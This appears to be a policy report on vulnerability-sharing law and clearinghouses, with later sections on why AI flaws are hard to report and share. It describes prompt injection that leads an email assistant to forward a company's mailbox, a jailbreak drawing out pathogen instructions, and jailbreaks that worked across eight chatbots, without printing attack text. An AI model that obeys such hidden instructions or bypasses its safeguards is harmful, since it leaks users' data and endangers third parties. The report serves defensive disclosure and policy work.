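A description of the flaw in version 5.3.17 of the bank's Java library is clearly an indicator, because the flaw is an attribute of software that lets an attacker get past the bank's controls. It qualifies even if nobody has attacked the flaw yet. The proof of concept is also an indicator, because it shows how to exploit the flaw. The backport and the firewall rule are defensive measures. But the Act covers only what is needed to describe the flaw, so the bank should leave out its customers' records and most details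 of its loan system.

#### A prompt that makes an agent leak data

The hidden instruction that makes a company's AI assistant forward the company's mailbox is a harder case. It probably counts as an indicator, because it is an unauthorised attempt to get confidential information and the assistant's tendency to follow such instructions is an attribute of software.

One doubt is whether the prompt defeated a security control. If the company had let the assistant send any email to anyone, a lawyer could argue that it didn't. The company could answer that the definition includes management controls, such as a policy that mailboxes are private. The other doubt is whether an AI agent counts as a "user". The Act also lists methods of tricking "a user with legitimate access" into helping an attacker, which describes the trick well, but Congress wrote this in 2015 with people in mind.

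#### A prompt that draws out dangerous science

The Act probably does not cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The Act defines a security control as something that protects a computer system or its data, but the safeguard this prompt gets past protects people from the chatbot's answer. The Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service from its definition of a cybersecurity threat, and this may be all the user has done.

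An AI company that warned a competitor about such a prompt should not ordinarily count on the Act's protection. It could argue that the prompt harms the model's "integrity", since the model no longer works as its developer intended, but that reading would make almost any unwanted answer a security matter. The case for protection is stronger if the prompt extracts secret information stored in the system, because then confidentiality is at stake.

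### What the shields do

The first protection is against lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a case against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act. To be protected, the company must follow the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, which requires it to share for a cybersecurity purpose, protect the information against unauthorised access, and remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

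Recipients must also obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information. This gives embargoes and Traffic Light Protocol labels some legal force, because a recipient that discloses a flaw against the sender's instructions is no longer complying with the Act and could lose its protection.

The liability protection covers the act of sharing and little else. If criminals use the flaw to steal customers' money, the customers can still sue the bank. Contracts also remain in force, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, so a bank that has promised a vendor to keep the vendor's flaws secret must still do so. Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, lists deploying defensive measures among the protected activities. The law does authorise companies to use defensive measures on their own systems, but its section on lawsuits mentions only monitoring, sharing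 and receiving.

Companies that share information with the federal government get two further protections. The U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold the information from anyone who requests it under public-records laws, which matters a great deal when a flaw has no fix. Regulators also may not use the information to act against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. The government can also use it to prosecute some crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

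The Act does not require anyone to share information, warn others or act on a warning. It also does not authorize federal agencies to withhold warnings from companies that contribute nothing. A private clearinghouse could exclude those companies, but Gold Eagle would need another legal basis to do so.

#### Where lawyers see doubt

A company that reports to the government gets the liability shield only if it uses the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, with a few exceptions. K&L Gates warned in July that a report sent through a platform run by a university might not count as sharing with the federal government. CISA has since moved its cases to VINCE-NT, which it runs itself, so this is probably less of a concern now. K&L Gates also suggests considering a separate federal programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, which has its own protections against public-records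 requests and regulatory use.

Wiley Rein advises companies that are unsure about the Act to look for protection in a clearinghouse's contract terms. A contract can require members to keep secrets and not to sue each other, but it cannot stop outsiders from suing, exempt government files from public-records laws or make an anticompetitive agreement legal.

The Act's protection is also uncertain for some international members. The Act lets companies share with other private organisations, including foreign ones, but the U.S. Code (2017) excludes foreign powers from its definitions. The Royal Bank of Canada, an early adopter of Lightwell, should qualify as a private company. A bank controlled by a foreign government might not, and a foreign government's cybersecurity agency would not. The Act also does not prevent anyone from suing in a Canadian or European court.

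### A law on short extensions

Congress passed the 2015 Act with a ten-year limit, and it expired on 30 September 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned at the time that companies might share less information without it. Congress restored the protections on 12 November, when it ended a government shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). They then lapsed again until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. The latest extension moved the expiry date from the end of September to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

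The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. (The law has the same initials as the agency.) Companies that shared information during the gaps were therefore protected after all, but they could not have known this when they decided whether to share.

If the Act expires while a flaw is under embargo, it could protect some messages about the flaw but not others. If a bank reports the flaw on 10 December, the Act would still protect that report after the 11th. If the clearinghouse then sends out a firewall rule for the flaw on the 14th, the Act would not protect the rule unless Congress had renewed the law.

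#### Why Congress has not renewed it for longer

Most of those involved want a long renewal. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to extend the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the bill includes the extension, which would run to 2035, but the Senate version does not. The Trump administration also wants a straightforward renewal.

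The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants it to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mostly to CISA's past work on false information online, which has little to do with the Act. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law. Paul may still see the renewal as his best chance to pass the amendment, because so many others want the bill.

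On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act. The Act was still in force that day, but the extension was not yet law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A longer renewal looks more likely next year, when Democrats will control the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a bill for a ten-year extension, is expected to chair the committee.

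#### How much harm have the lapses done?

The business groups say that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" while the Act lacked a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to sharing.

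The clearinghouses are partial evidence against that worry, because Lightwell, Athena, Akrites and Gold Eagle all started between May and July 2026, when the Act had only a few months left. But their first members were mostly large companies with legal departments, and a small hospital is more likely to do nothing if its lawyer cannot say what the law will be next month.

#### Does the Act need new definitions for AI?

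Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would still like Congress to update them. His example is distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. The attacker may only ask the model ordinary questions, so the case has the same weakness as the dangerous-science prompt. Daniel suggests renewing the Act unchanged for a medium period to give lawmakers time to write new definitions.

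The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, took up the subject on 20 November in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which describes how AI helps both attackers and defenders. In one case from June, an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Long-term liability protection is one of GAO's 16 policy options. Renewing the law unchanged would settle how long the protection lasts, but not whether it covers the dangerous-science prompt.

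### When rivals work together

Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices. Under the 2015 Act, companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up a market, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

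For most of a clearinghouse's work, it is clear what antitrust law allows. Two banks may tell each other about the flaw in the Java library and test the fix together, but they may not agree to stop buying from a vendor that is slow to patch, because that could be a boycott. As operators, IBM and Chainguard could probably agree, for security reasons, on the order in which finders tell the clearinghouses about a flaw. If they also agreed that one would serve banks and the other hospitals, they would be dividing the market.

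Membership rules are a less obvious risk. The Act gives outsiders no right to receive what members share, so a clearinghouse can turn companies away. But if a group of large banks kept out a smaller competitor to weaken it, the competitor could call this a boycott. Published membership criteria, which Lightwell Clearinghouse lacks, would make that accusation harder to support.

The antitrust risk was modest even before the Act. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But that statement does not prevent private lawsuits, so companies would still lose protection if the Act's exemption lapsed.

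#### The end of CIPAC

Companies also lost a forum for discussing threats privately with federal agencies when the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The department had created CIPAC in 2006 and exempted it from a law that generally requires groups advising the government to meet in public and open their records, because companies could not safely discuss unfixed flaws under those conditions.

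CIPAC helped companies with antitrust concerns because government officials took part in the meetings and witnessed what rivals discussed, but it did not make companies immune from antitrust law. Having officials present is most useful for conversations that the 2015 Act does not clearly cover. For example, a clearinghouse might ask power companies how long they need to install a fix before the flaw becomes public. Their answers could reveal business plans, and a private meeting of competitors on the subject could look suspicious.

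CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, will help clearinghouses if it has a similar exemption from holding public meetings and lets companies work on particular flaws as well as general policy. Even then, companies would need the 2015 Act's protections for what they send each other between meetings.

### Where reporting is compulsory

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities take the decision away from the company, but they apply to different flaws.

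| | US 2015 Act | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | Yes, since 1 September 2021 |
| Who must report? | Nobody | Manufacturers that sell hardware or software in the EU | Providers of network products in China |
| Which flaws? | None | Flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting | Any flaw in their products |
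| First deadline | None | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Who receives the report? | Anyone the company chooses | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

The United States is preparing its own compulsory system for reporting attacks on critical infrastructure. The final rule missed its October 2025 deadline and has been under White House review since 1 October, Bureaucracy Times reports.

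#### The European rule

Suppose a software company sells a product in the EU that contains the faulty Java library. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, it gets reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw. It must send an early warning by 10 a.m. on Wednesday and a fuller report by 10 a.m. on Friday. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available.

This rule does little damage to embargoes. Most of the flaws in a clearinghouse have never been exploited, as far as anyone knows, so companies have no duty to report them. Once attackers are using a flaw, secrecy protects users much less. The company reports to the authorities, not the public, and the national team can delay passing the report to other countries for good security reasons.

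The rule could still create a lot of duplicate paperwork. If ten members of a clearinghouse sell products containing the library, one warning that attackers are exploiting it could start ten separate 24-hour deadlines, and the authorities would get up to ten reports of the same flaw. A clearinghouse could help by recording when it told each member and supplying a description that all members can use. A bank that only runs the library in its own systems would not have to report under this rule, because it is not the manufacturer.

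#### The Chinese rule

China's rule is much harder to reconcile with an embargo, because it applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. If a clearinghouse tells a Chinese software company about a flaw in its product 30 days before disclosure, the company has to tell the ministry within two days. The ministry then knows at least 28 days before the public does, and the clearinghouse cannot control who else in the Chinese government learns of the flaw.

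The rules also forbid giving details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A Chinese researcher may therefore report a flaw to the foreign company that makes the product, but probably not to Lightwell or Athena. Even permitted reports can lead to penalties. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had reported Log4Shell to the Apache Software Foundation without promptly telling the ministry too.

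A clearinghouse can give less advance notice to companies that must report flaws within a set time of learning about them, as Microsoft did in 2025. If a company has 48 hours to report a flaw and learns of it six hours before the patch is released, it can wait until 42 hours after the release to report it. With five days' notice, it would have to report the flaw at least three days before the release.

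Excluding Chinese companies would not solve the problem, because some maintainers of popular open-source packages work for them. If a maintainer's employer also sells a product containing the package, telling the maintainer could start the 48-hour deadline. The safest course is to finish and test the fix before contacting the maintainer, shortly before disclosure. That leaves the maintainer very little time to object to a bad patch.

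## Why are flaws in AI systems harder to share than flaws in ordinary software?

A clearinghouse can share a flaw in a Java library because any engineer with the same version can run the same test, get the same result and install the same patch. This often isn't possible with flaws in AI models. An assistant may obey an instruction hidden in an email once and ignore it the next time. Even if the model's developer makes such failures rarer, it may have no patch to send to other companies whose assistants have the same weakness.

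### Proof becomes a matter of odds

Language model output is usually partly random, so the same input can produce different results. Suppose an instruction hidden in an email makes an AI assistant forward the user's mailbox in 3% of attempts. A reviewer who tries to reproduce the flaw 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it work, and may reject the report as false. But an attacker who sends the same email to 1,000 companies that use the assistant would get about 30 mailboxes.

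Fixes are also harder to check, because an attack that fails once may work on the next try. The developer has to compare how often the attack works before and after the change. A drop from 30 successes in 100 attempts to 22 in 100 could easily be chance. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 failed attempts in a row, and even then the result applies only to the wording used in those attempts.

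*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. Five cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason to refuse reports of some AI flaws. Meta, for example, rules out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

A recent report to OpenAI shows how a rule like this can go wrong. According to *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), ChatGPT answered an ordinary request with what looked like a stranger's medical records. A reviewer on Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, closed the report as "Not reproducible". OpenAI later reopened it after a broader internal review, said the problem occurred "only in narrow conditions", fixed it and paid $2,000.

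OpenAI did not confirm that the records were real, and the reviewer had good reason to question them because a chatbot can invent convincing patient records. Only OpenAI could check the output against its files. Uzonyi suspects a fault in a shared cache or in the system that retrieves uploaded documents. Either would be an ordinary software flaw, but it was still hard to prove because the model can make things up.

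### No version and no line of code

When a flaw in a software library becomes public, users can look up which versions contain it. They may not be able to do this for a hosted AI model, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can change the model, its standing instructions or its filters without announcing a new version. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Thursday, a researcher can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw, changed something else, or changed nothing and the attack failed by chance.

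Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that a flaw report needs to include the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the 12 reporting systems the paper compares either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

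A flaw in an AI model is hard to locate even when the exact version is known. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and developers usually can't trace the flaw to a few that they could correct. Krawczyk and colleagues note that this opacity can also make an attack harder to investigate.

Duplicate reports are also harder to recognise for AI systems, which matters because merging reports is one of a clearinghouse's main jobs. If two banks report crashes in a Java library, an engineer can check whether both come from the same faulty line, but nobody can look up whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness in a model. The CVE programme usually treats two flaws as separate if one could be fixed without fixing the other. That test is hard to apply to a model because retraining can change its response to many prompts at once.

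### One prompt, eight companies

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one that worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and another that worked on seven of them. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording across services.

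The centre notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its note on 25 April, which gave the first five 50 days to respond and X 17. Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies, although its Copilot is among the affected services. According to the note, various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability".

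If eight products contain the same faulty library, its maintainer can write one fix for all of them. These chatbots had no common maintainer, so each developer had to find its own fix. Coordinating these developers is also harder than coordinating the makers of Linux systems, because anyone can paste a leaked jailbreak into a chatbot without further work. But a developer that changes its hosted model early reveals less than an open-source project does, because outsiders can't read the change.

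CVE numbers are a poor way to record a jailbreak that works on several AI products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), products that share the faulty code share one number, while products with separate code should each get their own. A jailbreak that works on eight products could therefore receive as many as eight numbers, although defenders would think of it as a single attack.

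### Fixes that others cannot install

The model's developer can protect the email assistant by retraining the model to ignore hidden instructions. The company that uses the assistant can filter suspicious text out of incoming mail or require a person to approve every message the assistant sends outside the company.

Retraining a hosted model to fix a flaw helps all its users without any of them installing anything, which would have saved a great deal of work after Log4Shell. But it doesn't protect users of other companies' models, and it may have side effects, such as making the assistant ignore legitimate requests in a forwarded email.

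A filter is more like a firewall rule, and another company could copy it. But an attacker can respond by rewording the instruction, which takes much less skill than finding a new way to attack a Java library.

The approval step is the most dependable because it works even when the model follows the malicious instruction. Other companies can copy it, but they have to adapt it to their own agents. For example, a rule about outgoing email won't help an agent that pays invoices, which needs limits on payments.

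### Two reports compared

The two invented reports below show what this means for a clearinghouse. One concerns a memory bug in software that runs language models, and the other concerns the email assistant. The memory bug lets an attacker write data where the program should not allow it. Most of the fields in the reports come from the CVE rules, and the rest are details a clearinghouse would need.

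| Field | Memory bug in a model-serving program | Prompt injection against an email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | The serving program | The assistant, its mail connector and another company's hosted model |
| Affected versions | 2.0 to 2.4 | Connector 1.8; the model as it behaved on 3 and 4 November |
| Type of weakness | Writing outside the reserved memory | Failure to separate instructions from other text |
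| Location | One function that reads incoming requests | The model's behaviour, combined with permission to send mail |
| Proof | A request that crashes the program every time | Mailbox forwarded in 12 of 100 attempts |
| Severity | Similar for most installations | Depends on what the assistant can read and do |
| Who else is affected | Everyone running those versions | Unknown until others test their own agents |
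| Fix | Version 2.4.1 | Approval for outgoing mail; perhaps retraining later |
| Test of the fix | The same request no longer causes a crash | Several hundred attempts, with varied wording |
| Confidential details | Few | Emails, permissions and filter settings |

The email report could still get a CVE record, because the rules let a record identify a product by dates as well as versions and include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But the record would be less useful than one for the memory report. A bank that receives the memory report can search its machines for versions 2.0 to 2.4 and install 2.4.1. To act on the email report, it has to find out which of its agents read text from strangers, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the attack works on them.

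Some prompt injections fit a CVE record well, because the fit depends less on the attack method than on where the fix has to be made. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, displays the record of a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a discussion page about a bug or task). The record lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2). GitLab's customers could respond as they would to any other flaw, because the company had fixed this one in numbered releases of its own software.

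### Does a model flaw deserve a CVE number?

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Since August 2024, the organisations that assign CVE numbers may not refuse a flaw solely because it involves AI. Notes from a CVE Program workshop (2024) describe the change as opening the programme to flaws in both cloud services and AI.

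Applying the definition has been harder. In January 2025 the programme's AI working group reported that a survey on which cases should get a CVE number had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook on the question. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves.

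In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that a model which responds to a hostile prompt is working as designed, and that the application should have controlled who could query it or checked what they sent. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The fault there is in the application that passes the commands along, not in the database. NVIDIA also thinks a CVE number is pointless if it only records that a model is open to an attack that works on all models. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

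NVIDIA is right that a CVE number should help someone to act, but its comparison overlooks a difference in what application developers can fix. They can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives the application developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and the developer has no equally reliable way to keep them apart. Application developers can limit the damage if the email contains malicious instructions, but only the model's developer can make the model less likely to follow them.

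Under another CVE rule, getting past a detection system should not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern in question. If the programme applied this rule to a chatbot's safety filter, a jailbreak could receive a CVE number if the developer had promised to block that kind of request, but not if it had promised nothing. In unclear cases, however, the rules favour assigning a number so that people can identify and discuss the problem.

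#### How severe is it?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used to give Log4Shell its score of 10.0, rates flaws partly by how an attacker reaches them and how much they harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. This works best if a flaw does similar damage wherever it appears. But the same AI model might write birthday poems in one product and handle a bank's email in another, so the same flaw could do much more damage in the second.

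*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) tried to score the severity of a flaw common to many machine-learning systems, in which a manipulated input causes a misclassification. A single score would have to cover every use of these systems, including in a Tesla that could change lanes and crash. The paper concludes that the resulting score was probably unreasonable and suggests that the scoring system, CVSS, may be the cause.

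Published ratings of chatbot flaws show a similar problem. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) gives 6.5 out of 10 to a flaw that let users get ChatGPT to violate its policy by describing subjects in a picture. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality, even though the user had presumably supplied the picture. The CERT Coordination Center gave no score to the jailbreaks that worked on up to eight services, and called them "of low severity on their own".

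*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate records for AI, with an "AI-CVE" number, a list of AI weaknesses and a severity score designed for AI. Separate numbers might provide a place to record jailbreaks, but security teams would have to check a second list, and each record would still have a field for the model version, which outsiders may not know. The existing list of software weaknesses also now has an entry for prompt injection, which the GitLab record uses.

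The security non-profit OWASP is developing AIVSS, a score for AI agents, and released the latest version, 0.8, in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Spektion, a security company, explains that the score starts with the CVSS score of a published CVE, then accounts for the agent's own risks, the threat and any mitigations. This can distinguish the poem writer from the bank's assistant. But if the calculation has to start from a published CVE, it can't rate the many model flaws that never get one. Each company also has to work out the score for its own agents, so a clearinghouse couldn't send every member the same number.

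The 2021 paper recommended a method that produces a decision instead of a score and depends on who is deciding. CISA already uses this approach. In the GitLab record, it found no known exploitation, judged that attackers could not automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total. These roughly match three of the four variables in CISA's June directive. The fourth is whether the system is exposed to the internet. For an agent, better questions would be whether it reads text from strangers and what it can do without approval. A clearinghouse could supply the common facts and leave those questions to each member.

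### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues have the best evidence of how companies draw the line. They took their 264 vendors from nine AI product categories compiled by the research firm Gartner, then searched for reporting policies on the companies' websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found some kind of policy or security contact for 168 vendors and nothing for the other 96, or 36%.

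Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 pieces and sorted them by theme. To test whether the categories were clear enough to apply consistently, two of them independently sorted the same 100 pieces. They largely agreed, scoring 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

This is how often the policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw:

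| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by the security rule they break. They accepted 29 of 32 such flaws, which include unauthorised access to data. A researcher who can show that a prompt exposes another customer's files should therefore report the exposure, not just the jailbreak.

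Vendors most often excluded AI flaws because they had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven). Google noted that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". OpenAI argued that model safety problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and offered a separate channel without rewards. Anthropic, by contrast, invited reports on the safety of its models. A clearinghouse with all three as members would need its own definition of a flaw, or the same jailbreak would be valid for one member and out of scope for another.

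The numbers in the table are small, and they describe policies as of August 2025. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. For example, the developers of the coding tool Cursor had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although their policy didn't mention AI.

#### Do the policies match the harm?

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with real failures. Of the 1,130 incidents they took from the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, about 320 involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems.

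The mismatch arises partly because the database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot that spreads falsehoods than a security flaw that a company quietly fixes. Bug bounties are also meant for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which many of these failures are not. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that vendors neglect the most dangerous flaws. But it shows that a clearinghouse that used the vendors' definitions would miss many of the AI failures that reach the public.

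### May a researcher test the model?

Anyone can download Log4j and attack it on their own computer. To test a hosted model, a researcher has to send attacks to the developer's servers, usually under the developer's terms of use. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue. The 2015 Act protects some sharing of flaws, but it doesn't give researchers permission to test other people's systems.

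Some companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others. In total, roughly 54 companies offer one, or one in five of the full sample. Companies with detailed policies are more likely both to mention AI and to offer a safe harbour, which probably explains the difference.

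*In-house evaluation is not enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and others, called for standard reports, legal protection for outside researchers, and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. These proposals depend on each other. A safe harbour from one company doesn't cover tests on another company's services, so a researcher who wanted to try one jailbreak on eight services would need permission from several companies.

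Legal protection can also come with a duty of secrecy. Uzonyi wrote that, under the programme's terms, he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award unless OpenAI approved further disclosure. A researcher bound by such terms can't safely warn another developer whose product may have the same fault. A clearinghouse could help by asking all its members to sign the same safe harbour, which would also permit researchers to report to the clearinghouse.

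### What a company gives away

An AI developer that reports a flaw in its own model is admitting a weakness in its main product, unlike a bank that reports a flaw in a public Java library. A useful report may also contain secrets.

Reporting a flaw in an AI system can reveal secrets about the developer's defences. To explain how a prompt got past a filter, the developer may have to describe what the filter looks for. A rival could use this to improve its own filter, but an attacker who obtained the report would learn what else to try. The developer can't remove this risk with an update, as users of an ordinary software library can by installing a patch, because the next version of the filter will probably work in a similar way.

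A flaw may also come from a model's training. If a developer finds that its model follows hidden instructions because of the examples it learned from, the most useful warning to other developers would describe those examples. But the developer may not want to share them, since they may have been expensive and given the model an advantage. Google notes in its policy that AI models often include sensitive intellectual property, such as their architecture or weights (the numbers set during training).

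Reports of real attacks can also expose customers. A record of the attack on the email assistant would include the hostile message, the emails the assistant read, and the tools it could use. Removing everything confidential, not just the customer's name, may leave too little for another company to reproduce the attack, especially if it worked only in a long conversation or with a particular set of documents.

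Companies can avoid these problems by sharing almost nothing. OpenAI told Uzonyi that it had fixed the fault in ChatGPT but did not explain how. Details might have helped attackers, and OpenAI said its analysis was not finished. But if the cause was a common design for caches or document retrieval, other AI companies may have the same fault and be unable to learn about it from OpenAI's fix.

### How much can existing channels handle?

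Many flaws in AI products don't need a new sharing system. CERT/CC lists two jailbreaks alongside flaws in PandasAI and PyTorch Lightning, software packages for working with data and AI models. In PandasAI, a prompt injection could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. A clearinghouse for ordinary software could handle the flaws in both packages.

The same is true of connectors, the programs that link a model to email, files or payments. If the email assistant's connector by default lets it email anyone without approval, the connector's developer can release a version that requires approval. Under the CVE rules, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities. A patch like this prevents most of the damage, because an assistant that follows a hidden instruction can't leak the mailbox if the connector blocks the message.

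Existing channels could handle most reports if the CVE programme's working group is right that most problems arise in applications. AI companies would still have to use those channels, and many vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample had no reporting channel.

Some flaws in AI systems can't be fixed by repairing the software around the model. When a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen, the answer itself is the danger. Prompt injections can also keep working elsewhere after one product is patched. If a company limits what its email assistant may do, the underlying model is just as likely to follow a hidden instruction in the next agent built on it. The model's developer needs to hear about the attack too, but Longpre and colleagues found that organisations don't usually pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to tell everyone affected.

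## Who collects and shares flaws in AI systems today?

A researcher who discovers that the email assistant obeys hidden instructions can tell a public database, the companies concerned, a government agency, or all of them, but none of these will do what Lightwell or Athena does for a flaw in a Java library. The databases describe flaws without fixing them. Six large AI developers exchange information about flaws privately, but outside researchers can't take part. The US government has planned a sharing centre for AI since July 2025 but does not appear to have opened it.

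### Public collections

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which works much like the CVE list. Contributors submit flaws, each flaw gets an identifier and a short description, and anyone can read the entries. In their March 2026 survey, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The CVE list gains tens of thousands of entries a year. AVID also had ten reports of concrete cases, two of them from 2025, so the project was still active.

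AVID's size is a poor guide to how many flaws AI systems have. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for AI flaws did not know which reporting channels existed, and that people often post jailbreaks on social media instead. The email flaw might also fit AVID badly because it depends largely on what the company allows its assistant to do. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, AVID concentrates on flaws that arise during a model's development and does not cover the model's later use, although AVID's own classification includes a deployment stage.

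The AI Incident Database is much larger because it collects events, specifically alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. Anyone can search it. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents. The email flaw would count as an incident once it had harmed or nearly harmed someone. Until then it would be an "issue", the database's term for a potential harm.

Almost every entry in the incident database has a title, a description, a date, the system involved, the organisation that deployed it, and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. Editors can also classify the technical cause and the type of harm, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries lack these classifications. A bank could therefore learn that another organisation's AI assistant had leaked email, but not what to change in its own assistant.

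MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. A security team can use it to identify an attack and see what the attacker might try next. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS more useful for day-to-day defence than AVID or the guidance from Google and the EU's cybersecurity agency, because a company can build it into its existing threat feeds.

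MITRE also collects incident reports. It shares them with other organisations but has no way to publish them, so outsiders can read about the methods but not the individual reports. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that found 89 real attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined. Another analysis classed 500 attacks from a dataset named after ATLAS, with 53.6% aimed at the model, 35.2% at its data and 11.2% at its deployment. These figures seem to conflict with the CVE working group's view that most problems arise in applications, but a collection of known attacks partly reflects what researchers chose to study, so it can't show how often each kind occurs.

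### One form for several recipients

The email researcher would have to fill in a different form for almost every channel. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them. These are the details for five, with FLARE-AI, the form they built themselves, in the last row:

| Channel | Accepts | Required fields (total) | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with other organisations | Allows publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
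| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 (13–19) | No | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 (19) | Yes | No | Yes |
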